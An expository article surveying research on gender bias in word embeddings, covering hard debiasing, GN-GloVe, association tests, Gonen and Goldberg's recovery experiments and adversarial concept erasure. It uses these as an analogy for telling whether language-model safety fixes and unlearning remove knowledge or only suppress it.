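# Bias that survives debiasing, and what it shows about superficial safety fixes in language models

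## Gender bias in word vectors and the first method of removing it

Debiasing means changing a machine-learning system so that it stops reproducing a social stereotype it learned from its training data. Some of the best-known work on debiasing concerns gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language-processing programs. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that two prominent debiasing methods had mostly hidden the gender bias in word embeddings, because much of it could still be recovered from the debiased embeddings.

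The same kind of question arises when people try to make a language model safe. A chat model that refuses a dangerous request may lack the knowledge needed to answer it, or may still have all of it, and the refusal looks the same either way. Word embeddings are the simplest place to study this problem because the whole debiasing method fits into a few lines of algebra.

### Vectors, directions and probes

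A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers learned from text so that words used alike get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the dot product of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers position by position and adding the results. If both vectors have length one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

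Differences between vectors carry meaning too. Subtracting *woman* from *man* gives roughly the same result as subtracting *queen* from *king*, which suggests that gender varies along a particular direction in the space. A vector's projection onto a direction is the distance it extends along that direction. Projecting a direction out means setting that distance to zero and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged.

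Modern language models also use lists of numbers, called activations. A word vector is the same wherever the word occurs, while a language model computes new activations at each of its layers for each piece of text. Researchers often examine vectors or activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as gender, from them. If the probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the vectors or activations contain information about that property. Concept erasure is the attempt to make such a probe fail. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of vectors that represent laptops. After colour is successfully erased, nobody can predict a laptop's colour from its vector, but its other properties remain predictable.

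A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose, and is usually much shorter. Safety fine-tuning, for example, teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a widely used word embedding built from Google News articles, which represents each of three million words and phrases as 300 numbers. The vector arithmetic that pairs *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen* also pairs them with *computer programmer* and *homemaker*. The researchers worried that a search engine using such vectors to rank computer science students' web pages would put John's page above Mary's, even if the pages differed only in the name, because the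 vectors for computing terms lie closer to male names.

Their method first separates words that are gendered by definition and should stay that way, such as *brother* and *businesswoman*, from all other words, such as *nurse* and *shoes*, which should be neutral. They picked 218 gender-specific words with the help of dictionary definitions, trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449, and treated the remaining words as neutral.

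Next they needed the direction itself. A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to it, since *man* is also an exclamation and a verb. So they took ten pairs, among them *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*, subtracted one member from the other, and computed the first principal component of the ten differences, meaning the line along which those differences mostly lie. One component accounted for the majority of the variation. Call it $g$, a vector of length one. The gender bias of a neutral word $w$ is then its projection $\vec{w}\cdot g$, and the bias of a whole embedding is an average over the set $N$ of neutral words:

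$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(\vec{w},g)|^c$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. With $c=1$, the score for 327 occupation words was 0.08.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a word's projection on the line from *she* to *he* matches what people mean by a stereotype. They asked US crowd workers to rate occupations, with ten workers rating each word, and found a rank correlation of 0.51 between the ratings and the projections. This is good evidence that the projection captures stereotype, but much weaker evidence that it captures all of it, as the repair requires.

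The repair, which they call hard debiasing, has two steps. Neutralising removes the gender component of every neutral word and rescales the result to length one:

$$\vec{w}\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\|\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Equalising then adjusts the gendered pairs. Take the average of the two vectors in a pair, project $g$ out of that average, and call what remains $\nu$. The new vectors are

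$$\vec{e}_1=\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g,\qquad \vec{e}_2=\nu-\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

After this step, the two words differ only in gender, and they lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero along the gender line. *Babysit* is then exactly as close to *grandfather* as to *grandmother*, though it may still be closer to both than to *guy* and *gal*.

Every neutral word is now equally distant from both members of every equalised pair. A neutral word has no component along $g$, and the difference between the pair's vectors, $\vec{e}_1-\vec{e}_2$, lies entirely along $g$, so their dot product is zero. This holds by construction, whatever text the embedding was trained on.

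Bolukbasi and colleagues were not the first to propose something of the sort. They credit Benjamin Schmidt, who in 2015 suggested a simpler version that deleted one dimension for each gender pair. They also saw a gap in their own definition. *Receptionist* lies closer to *softball* than to *football*, and neither sport is gendered by definition. They named this indirect bias, and proposed to measure it by how much the similarity of two words changes when one projects $g$ out of both:

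$$\beta(w,v)=\left(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{v}-\frac{\vec{w}_\perp\cdot\vec{v}_\perp}{\|\vec{w}_\perp\|\,\|\vec{v}_\perp\|}\right)\Big/\;\vec{w}\cdot\vec{v}$$

Here $\vec{w}_\perp$ is $\vec{w}$ without its gender component. By this measure, gender explained 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*. But the measure counts only the component along $g$ as gender, so it also falls to zero for every pair of neutral words after neutralising. Bolukbasi and colleagues had no ground truth for indirect bias, so they gave only an example of how debiasing affected it. After debiasing, *receptionist* moved down the list of occupations nearest the softball end of the scale, but *bookkeeper*, eighth on their own list of the most female occupations, still ranked fourth.

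### A test that needs no gender direction

In the same summer Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, approached the subject from psychology. (*Science* published the final version in 2017, with the first author as Aylin Caliskan.) Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair one concept with another; most people are faster to pair flowers with pleasant words than insects with pleasant words. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It takes two sets of target words $X$ and $Y$, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, such as career and family words. The association of one word is

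$$s(w,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

and the effect size compares the two target sets:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The largest possible value is 2. The p-value is the fraction of all other ways of dividing the target words between the two sets that give a larger difference than the observed one.

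On a standard web-trained embedding, the test with flowers and insects gave an effect size of 1.50. The association of male names with career words and female names with family words had an effect size of 1.81, and the association of male terms with science and female terms with the arts had one of 1.24. In a related analysis, the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women who held those jobs, so the vectors partly reflect accurate labour statistics. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that a system that learns from human culture cannot be entirely free of prejudice, and that designers have to compensate for it.

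These effects may be smaller than measured. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. The test still has the advantage that it doesn't require finding a gender direction first.

### Confining gender to one coordinate

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, had two complaints about hard debiasing. It relies on a classifier to decide which words are neutral, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the vectors. It also throws away gender information that a medical researcher, say, might need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, acts during training. It builds on GloVe, a standard method that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other, and it splits each vector into a long neutral part $w^{(a)}$ and a single last coordinate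 $w^{(g)}$ reserved for gender. Training minimises

$$J=J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

The term $J_G$ is GloVe's ordinary objective. $J_D$ pushes male-definition words and female-definition words apart in the last coordinate; in its simplest form it is minus the distance between the two groups' sums there. $J_E$ penalises neutral words for any gender component in the rest of the vector:

$$J_E=\sum_{w\in N}\big(w^{(a)}\cdot v_g\big)^2$$

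The sum runs over the set $N$ of neutral words. The vector $v_g$ is the average difference between the male and female words in a list of pairs, and the program recomputes it at the start of each pass through the data. A user who wants gender-free vectors can then drop the last coordinate.

Zhao and colleagues compared plain GloVe, GloVe after hard debiasing, and their own vectors, all from the same Wikipedia text.

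| | GloVe | Hard-debiased GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection of occupation words on the he–she line | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| Word similarity (WS353) | 62.0 | 61.2 | 62.8 |
| Analogies (Google) | 70.8 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| Gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences (WinoBias) | 30.2 | 15.7 | 20.5 |

The last row comes from a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", *he* refers to the CEO, and the reversed version replaces *he* with *she*. A smaller gap means the program performs more similarly on the two versions. Dropping the gender coordinate reduced GN-GloVe's gap further, to 16.1.

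GN-GloVe was best at preserving gender in words that are gendered by definition. In a test of which of four word pairs was most like *he* and *she*, the closest match was a definitional pair, such as *waiter* and *waitress*, 97.7% of the time for GN-GloVe, compared with 80.2% for GloVe and 84.1% for the hard-debiased vectors.

### Why both methods looked successful

Both methods worked, according to the evidence their designers gathered. Bolukbasi and colleagues had crowd workers judge the top 150 analogies that the embedding produced for *she* and *he*. The workers judged 19% of them stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% afterwards. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to what", the embedding gave *nurse* before debiasing and *physician* afterwards. Scores on two standard tests of word similarity barely changed (62.3 to 62.4, and 54.5 to 54.1), and the score on ordinary analogies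 stayed at 57.0.

Yet most of these tests of bias measure the quantity that the methods minimise. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the projection on the gender line is both the target and the score. The analogy test measures it less directly. Its generator scores a pair of words by how nearly parallel their difference is to *she* minus *he*. If *she* and *he* are one of the equalised pairs, their difference lies exactly along $g$, while the difference between any two neutral words is at right angles to $g$. Two neutral words therefore score zero, and the generator lists only pairs with positive scores. A stereotyped pair such as *nurse* and *surgeon* drops off the list however close *nurse* remains to *receptionist*.

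The pronoun test is better evidence because it involves a separate program doing a useful task. But it still depends on how *he* and *she* relate to occupations, which is the relation both methods set out to change. The association test, which uses lists of names, would have been a more independent check. Zhao and colleagues cite the work that introduced it but do not use it in their evaluation.

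The similarity scores were meant to show that debiasing had not damaged the word vectors, and they do. They also show that most words kept their old neighbours, which is where Gonen and Goldberg looked for the bias. They accepted that the original method removes the gender direction from neutral words perfectly, but denied that this direction was the whole of the bias.

### Suppression and removal

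Their contrast between hiding and removing must be defined more precisely before it can be applied to language models. Suppression is a fix that keeps the target, whether a stereotype or a piece of dangerous knowledge, from showing up in the usual test but leaves it recoverable. Removal is a fix that makes the target at least as hard to recover as it would be from a system that never had it.

The clearest statement of that standard comes from work on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lack chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the task as minimizing the distance $D(p_u,p^*)$, where $p_u$ is the output distribution of the repaired model and $p^*$ is that of a never-trained baseline, a model retrained without the unwanted data. They also sort methods by whether their designers intend removal or only suppression, and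 they report evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it, so a designer's intent is weak evidence of what a method does.

The never-trained baseline also has limits. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that retraining can leave out particular documents but cannot target a pattern spread across many of them, and that a model may still generate something close to what it never saw. Gender stereotypes are spread in this way, and nobody has a large body of ordinary English without them, so a never-trained baseline for gender bias is hard even to specify. A baseline for dangerous knowledge is sometimes easier to specify, because the knowledge may come from documents that one can find and exclude.

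There are three places to look for the difference between suppression and removal. The easiest to check is the system's outputs, such as a model's answers about the targeted knowledge or the analogies an embedding produces. Outputs can reveal a failed fix, but both suppression and removal produce clean outputs. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, therefore rank behavioural suppression as the lowest of three levels of forgetting. The next level is weakened internal representations, and the highest is equivalence to a model that never had the data.

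The second place to look is the model's internal representations. An investigator trains a classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept in the vectors or activations. If the probe succeeds, the information survived, but failure doesn't prove that it was removed, because a different kind of classifier might succeed.

The third is behaviour after brief retraining, which is measured with a relearning test. The investigator fine-tunes the repaired model on a small amount of related material and measures how quickly the missing knowledge returns. Any capable model learns something from a few examples, so the speed means little unless it is compared with that of a baseline model that was never trained on that knowledge and is given the same material.

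## Why the bias can still be recovered after the gender direction is removed

Hard debiasing removes one direction from 300-dimensional vectors and leaves the rest of each vector unchanged. If the rest also varies with gender, a stereotyped word keeps its stereotyped neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg's key observation was that most pairs of words are about as similar after debiasing as before, even though their relation to *he* and *she* has changed.

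### A four-word example

In a simplified example, an embedding has only two coordinates. The first is gender, with female words on the negative side. The second is another property that varies with gender in the training text, such as whether a job mostly involves looking after people or running ships and machines.

| Word | Original vector | After removing gender |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
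| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| captain | (0.6, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| engineer | (0.5, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

Suppose *she* is (−1, 0) and *he* is (1, 0). The original vector for *nurse* has a dot product of 0.6 with *she* and −0.6 with *he*. Removing the gender direction makes both products zero for all four words, so any measure based on that direction shows no bias. But the second coordinate is still positive for *nurse* and *receptionist* and negative for *captain* and *engineer*. The distance from *nurse* to *receptionist* falls from 0.14 to 0.10, and the distance from *nurse* to *captain* falls from 1.92 to 1.50. *Receptionist* is still by far the closer word, so anyone who knows its gender stereotype can guess that of *nurse*.

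Removing the first coordinate fails here only because it is correlated with the second. If the second coordinate had been 0.8 for *nurse*, −0.7 for *receptionist*, 0.7 for *captain* and −0.8 for *engineer*, setting the first to zero would have left no way to separate the female words from the male ones.

The same reasoning applies in 300 dimensions. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gender components of two words $w$ and $v$, and let $\vec{w}_\perp$ and $\vec{v}_\perp$ be what remains of their vectors without those components. Then

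$$\|\vec{w}-\vec{v}\|^2=(a-b)^2+\|\vec{w}_\perp-\vec{v}_\perp\|^2$$

Projecting out gender removes the term $(a-b)^2$ from the squared distance between two words. Words with the same stereotype have similar gender components $a$ and $b$, so they stay about as close as they were. Words with opposite stereotypes move closer together, but usually only slightly. In the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, the gender component of occupation words had an average magnitude of 0.08. For two occupations with components of 0.08 and −0.08, the squared distance falls by about 0.026, which is small compared with the squared distance of 2 between unit vectors at right angles.

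The correlations between gender and other attributes come from the training text. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, give the example of *handsome*, *sentimental* and *engineer*. A sentence such as "He is a handsome engineer" follows two gender stereotypes at once, so *handsome* appears near *engineer* more often than *sentimental* does, even if nobody believes that engineers are more handsome than sentimental. The pattern also appears in sentences that never mention gender, because an engineer of unstated gender is more likely to be a man. An embedding learns the link between *handsome* and *engineer* directly from these sentences, and equalising the words' distances to *he* and *she* doesn't remove it.

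### Five experiments on debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg compared the hard-debiased Google News embedding with the original, and GN-GloVe, another debiased embedding, with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They left out words that are gendered by definition. For each remaining word, they measured its original bias by its projection on the he–she line in the biased embedding, then checked how much of that bias they could recover from the debiased vectors.

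| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender, 1,000 most biased words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of original bias with bias of neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation for occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

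The clustering test applied k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by closeness, to the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words. The algorithm had no access to the gender labels, and a random division would match them about half the time.

The next test measured a word's bias by the percentage of male-biased or female-biased words among its nearest neighbours, instead of by its projection. After debiasing, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. The correlation between the new measure and the old one fell only slightly, which suggests that debiasing had not scattered the stereotyped words. The third experiment repeated the comparison for the occupations that both debiasing teams had used, where hard debiasing made a more noticeable difference.

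The fourth test was the association test of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. Gonen and Goldberg represented gender with eight male and eight female first names, because both methods already handle words like *girl* and *brother* well. They tested how the names were associated with career versus family words, mathematics versus arts words, and science versus arts words. The p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 for the hard-debiased vectors, and 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe.

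All six p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a p-value doesn't measure how strong the remaining association is. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) reported effect sizes in *Double-Hard Debias* for similar tests on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, and the two methods differed considerably. Hard debiasing cut the science–arts effect from 0.88 to 0.16 and the mathematics–arts effect from 0.55 to 0.07, but the career–family effect only fell from 1.81 to 1.55. GN-GloVe reduced none of the three, and its mathematics–arts effect was 1.21, more than twice that of plain GloVe.

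The association test also has flaws. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that when each set contains a single word, the effect size is always as large as possible, in one direction or the other. By choosing suitable words, they could get a result in which *door* was significantly more male than *curtain*, or significantly more female. Sets of eight names are much less open to this. But the test also assumes that the male and female words are equally common in the training text, which may not be true of sixteen first names.

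The last experiment is the most important in practice. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 most biased words, half male-biased and half female-biased, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which half a word came from, and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries between groups, misclassified about 70 words with the original Google News vectors and about 445 after hard debiasing. It misclassified about 54 with GloVe and about 139 with GN-GloVe. The words tested were among the most stereotyped in the vocabulary, so the results don't show how well anyone could recover the much weaker bias of an ordinary word.

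### The direction as a measure of bias

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". In the four-word example, the first coordinate is an excellent indicator of which words are stereotyped as female. But the stereotype also shaped the second coordinate, and deleting the first doesn't undo that effect.

Gonen and Goldberg illustrated the danger with a classifier that screens résumés. Suppose a company trains it on past hiring decisions that favoured men, after deleting every mention of gender. The classifier can still learn that applicants whose résumés contain certain male-stereotyped words tended to get the job. Since those words lie near other male-stereotyped words in the embedding, it will also favour résumés that use the others. This doesn't depend on *he* or *she*, so making every word equally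 distant from them doesn't prevent it. They thought this a more likely route to discrimination than the offensive analogies that had made the subject famous, which they called "party tricks".

Real résumés contain such cues. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained models to predict applicants' self-reported gender from 709,000 résumés sent to technology firms, and found a significant amount of gendered information. Removing a gender subspace from the embeddings did not hide this information effectively. Deleting the words that best predicted gender worked much better, but beyond a certain point it made the screening algorithm perform worse. These results support the example's premise that the cues exist and survive debiasing, but they don't establish whether a given screening program would use them to favour men.

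Bolukbasi and colleagues saw part of the problem in 2016, when they named indirect bias and listed reducing it among the goals of debiasing. The term follows a distinction in research on discrimination between decisions that use a sensitive attribute and decisions that use its correlates. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledged this earlier work in a footnote, but objected that it neither measured how extensive indirect bias was before and after debiasing nor offered a way to deal with it. The objection is mostly fair. Bolukbasi and colleagues did have a formula for indirect bias, but applied it only to a few examples. Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 experiments added evidence of how extensive the bias was.

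### What projection can guarantee

Ethayarajh and colleagues published a theoretical defence of projection the same year. GloVe and similar methods in effect compress a large table $M$, which records how strongly each word is associated with each other word in the training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word $w$ unbiased with respect to a list of word pairs if $M_{w,x}=M_{w,y}$ for every pair $(x,y)$ on the list. For example, *door* is unbiased with respect to *man* and *woman* if it is equally associated with both. They proved that projecting out all the differences $\vec{x}-\vec{y}$ makes every word outside the list unbiased in this sense.

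The proof is short. In an ideal embedding, $M_{w,x}$ is the dot product of $\vec{w}$ with a second vector for $x$, called its context vector, and under the proof's assumptions the context vector is just the word vector multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Therefore

$$M_{w,x}-M_{w,y}=\lambda\,\vec{w}\cdot(\vec{x}-\vec{y})$$

and the projection makes the right-hand side zero. The result requires an embedding that reproduces the table without error. It also requires that nobody rescale the vectors to length one beforehand, and that the projection remove the whole space spanned by the differences. Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues designed it breaks both of these last conditions, since it starts from rescaled vectors and removes only one principal component.

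Ethayarajh and colleagues described the corrected procedure as equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus, but the guarantee covers only the word pairs on the procedure's list. A word that is neutral between *man* and *woman* may still be closer to *policewoman* than to *policeman*, because the difference between those two vectors can point in a different direction from the one removed. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender.

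A longer list of gendered pairs would probably not be enough, because the definition does not restrict the association between *nurse* and *receptionist*. An embedding can satisfy the definition for every gendered pair in English and still keep those two words close together. Under the stated conditions, projection can remove direct bias completely and leave indirect bias in place, so the theorem and the experiments are compatible.

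### What score should a fair embedding get?

Several researchers have assumed that the clusters in a fair embedding would match gender no better than chance. Wang and colleagues describe an embedding that scores 50% as "perfectly unbiased". *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) likewise assumes that the 1,000 most biased words should not form distinct clusters.

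This is hard to defend. Nurses and receptionists often work in the same building and deal with the same patients, so the two words would be neighbours even in text written by people with no gender stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the same point about *mathematician* and *geometry*, which both lean male but are similar for an obvious reason. Gonen later co-wrote a paper that accepted it too, *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay et al., 2019), which says that eliminating indirect bias entirely is not necessarily the goal, since *engineer* and *car* may be associated for reasons that have little to do with gender. George and colleagues object more generally that one can partly predict a word's stereotype from its ordinary meaning, so it is unclear how widely a fair embedding should scatter stereotyped words.

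In the 2019 experiments, the male-biased words included *rookie*, *teammates*, *training camp* and *knee surgery*, and the female-biased words included *bra*, *breastfeeding*, *diets* and *sew*. A clustering algorithm would group much of the sports vocabulary together regardless of sportswriters' views about women. Some of the 92.5% match must therefore reflect topic, but nobody knows how much.

The case against hard debiasing depends on how accurate a classifier would be on vectors that had the same meanings but no gender stereotypes, which no one has measured. Hard debiasing lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98.25% to 88.88%. Measured from chance, which is 50%, it removed about 19% of the classifier's advantage. If the right baseline were 85%, it would have removed about 71% of the excess, and "mostly hiding" would be the wrong description. For GN-GloVe, the same calculation gives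 4% from chance and 16% from the 85% baseline, so the case against it is strong either way.

The closest thing to a baseline never trained on the bias comes from changing the training text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues chose each document with a probability of one half and swapped words such as *man* and *woman* in the chosen ones. They also swapped first names, using 2,500 pairs of male and female names matched for how common and how gender-specific they are. They then trained new word vectors on the altered text. The purity of the gender clusters, which measures how closely the clusters match the gender labels, fell by 58% on a collection of news text and by 39% on Wikipedia. But a classifier trained on 1,000 words still recovered the original gender labels of 88.9% of 4,000 test words on Wikipedia, in a setup adapted from the 2019 test.

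Swapping doesn't remove all stereotypes from the text, so that 88.9% isn't the missing baseline, and it doesn't show that most of what survives hard debiasing is harmless meaning. If *handsome* and *engineer* occur together too often because of gender, they still occur together just as often after swapping changes *he* to *she*.

An experiment by George and colleagues makes this precise by using invented words. They made up twenty adjectives and twenty nouns, labelled half of each feminine and half masculine, and added 32,000 sentences of the form "she/he is a [adjective] [noun]" to a larger body of real text. Each pair of a feminine adjective and a feminine noun appeared 90 times with *she* and 10 times with *he*. Masculine pairs had the reverse counts, and each mixed pair appeared 30 times with each pronoun. Among the sentences with *she*, the adjective gives no information about the noun,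 and the same is true of *he*. Any association between the adjectives and nouns therefore comes from gender, so the correct score after removing gender is zero, whereas the correct score is usually unknown.

Matching pairs occur 100 times in total and mixed pairs 60 times. Swapping the pronouns in half of the sentences doesn't change those totals, so it cannot remove the association between adjectives and nouns. The median effect size of that association was 1.998 in the unmodified embedding, out of a maximum of 2. George and colleagues designed a method to reduce indirect bias. It estimates how often two words would occur together if one of them had no link to gender, and corrects the counts before training. This lowered the median to 1.41, so most of the indirect association remained even though the right answer was known and the method aimed directly at it.

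A fair embedding also has to keep some information about gender. Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *OSCaR* that projection can be both too weak and too aggressive, because it leaves residual bias but also disturbs valid associations, such as that between *pregnant* and *mother*. Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured this kind of damage with 506 analogies that should still hold after debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On the news text, the error rate rose from 9.3% for the original vectors to 27.1% for the best version of hard debiasing. On Wikipedia, it rose from 8.7% to 18.8%.

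### Methods designed to pass the new tests

Researchers soon began designing debiasing methods to do better on the clustering test. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) presented a nonlinear method and reported that it lowered Gonen and Goldberg's clustering measures. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction, so their method removes one direction that they associate with frequency before applying hard debiasing. As evidence of the distortion, they doubled the number of sentences containing *boy* and retrained an embedding. The length of the difference between *boy* and *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*.

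On the largest set of words they tested, the match between clusters and gender fell from 68.1% with hard debiasing alone to 59.5% with the extra step. For the Google News vectors, it fell from 79.8% to 56.7%. But Wang and colleagues chose which direction to remove by trying each candidate and keeping the one with the lowest clustering score on the 500 most biased words of each gender. They then reported clustering scores on sets that include those same words as evidence of success. Like the original evaluations, this tests the method on the measure it was designed to minimize. Their pronoun test is more persuasive because they didn't use it to choose the direction. On the harder type of sentence, the gap between stereotyped and reversed versions was 29.0 points with plain GloVe, 19.7 after hard debiasing and 7.7 with the new method.

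A low clustering score is also weak evidence that the information has gone. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that words clustered much less tightly, but a classifier still succeeded on the same Wikipedia vectors. k-means splits words along the most prominent division between them, while a trained classifier can detect a much fainter one. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) applied the projection step of hard debiasing to another set of GloVe vectors, removing between one and ten directions. None of these projections significantly affected how well a classifier could predict gender. Wang and colleagues did not test a classifier, so their results don't show how much gender information their vectors still contain.

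Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, tried to reduce the closeness between words only where gender explains it. They used Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula for indirect bias and called two neighbours "illicit" if removing the gender direction changes their similarity by more than a small fraction. They identified illicit neighbours in the original embedding, then checked which were still close in the debiased one. Their method pushes a word away from its illicit neighbours while keeping it near its original position. On their measure of illicit closeness, which runs from 0 to 1, plain GloVe scored 0.115, hard debiasing 0.069 and the new method 0.040. GN-GloVe scored 0.142, which is worse than plain GloVe.

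This is a more reasonable target than random clusters, because it would leave *mathematician* near *geometry* if gender contributes little to their similarity. But it again defines gender by a single direction, the assumption that Gonen and Goldberg challenged. In the four-word example, it would miss any part of the stereotype that lies in the second coordinate. Kumar and colleagues also used the same formula to choose which neighbours to push away and to score the result.

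George and colleagues preferred to test particular stereotypes, so they used the association test to measure how strongly embeddings associate stereotypically masculine and feminine adjectives with masculine and feminine professions. They trained each embedding ten times because the scores varied a lot between runs. The median effect size was 1.14 for ordinary GloVe, 1.03 after counterfactual swapping and 0.81 with their own method. Zero may not be the right target even for this test. The feminine adjectives included *sympathetic* and *sensitive*, and the feminine professions included *therapist*, so part of the association comes from what therapists do.

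### Is recoverable gender information harmful in itself?

The résumé example assumes that a program will use gender information if it can, but evidence from actual tasks is mixed. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) reported that bias scores calculated from embeddings do not correlate with bias in the programs that use them. If so, an embedding's score doesn't establish whether an application that uses it is fair.

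Ravfogel and colleagues measured both how well gender could be recovered and how unfair the outcomes were, in a task close to résumé screening. They used the language model BERT to convert short online biographies to vectors, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession from these. They measured unfairness as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the correct profession, combined across professions. Before any erasure, a probe predicted gender from the vectors with 99.3% accuracy, and the gap was 0.145. After they applied a stronger erasure method than hard debiasing, the probe's accuracy fell to 52.5%, about the level of always guessing the more common gender. The gap fell only to 0.109, three quarters of its original size.

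The connection between predicting gender and unfair outcomes was weaker still in a version of BERT that Ravfogel and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict professions. Erasure cut the probe's accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap only fell from 0.123 to 0.117. They concluded that the connection "is not clear cut". One possible reason is that their method blocks only linear classifiers. In their word-vector experiments, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender with more than 90% accuracy after erasure.

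Recoverable gender information is therefore better understood as a risk than as a harm in itself. A later program can use it to discriminate, and whether it does depends on its training data and task. People who publish an embedding for general use control neither, so they have good reason to care about what a classifier can recover. The developer of a particular résumé screener can also measure how it treats men and women.

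## Stronger methods of erasing a concept and what they leave behind

Hard debiasing removes a direction that its designers choose in advance by comparing pairs such as *she* and *he*. Later methods treat gender as whatever a classifier can detect, and change the vectors until the classifier fails. This is a better target because it includes the information carried by a word's neighbours. But each method protects against a particular kind of classifier, and other kinds could usually still detect the concept.

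### Training against an adversary

Goldberg had tested a method of this sort the year before he and Gonen published their critique of hard debiasing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied neural networks that process Twitter messages. An encoder turns a message $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, and a classifier $c$ uses the vector for a main task, such as predicting whether the message expresses positive or negative sentiment. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict a protected attribute $z$, such as the author's race, from the same vector. Training reduces the adversary's error by adjusting the adversary, and increases it by adjusting the encoder:

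$$\min_{adv}\;L\big(adv(h(x)),z\big),\qquad \min_{h,\,c}\;L\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(adv(h(x)),z\big)$$

Here $L$ measures prediction error, $y$ is the correct answer to the main task, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the encoder to increase the adversary's error. A program inferred the race labels from an author's location and dialect, so they were only proxies. Each group supplied half of the messages, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

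After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which looks like complete erasure. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on the same messages. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, but it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on those messages and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, an attacker had reached 64.5%, so the method removed some of the information.

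The leak was larger when the main task was to predict whether a message mentioned another user. On that task, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.1% for race and from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender. The adversary itself scored about 50% in each case.

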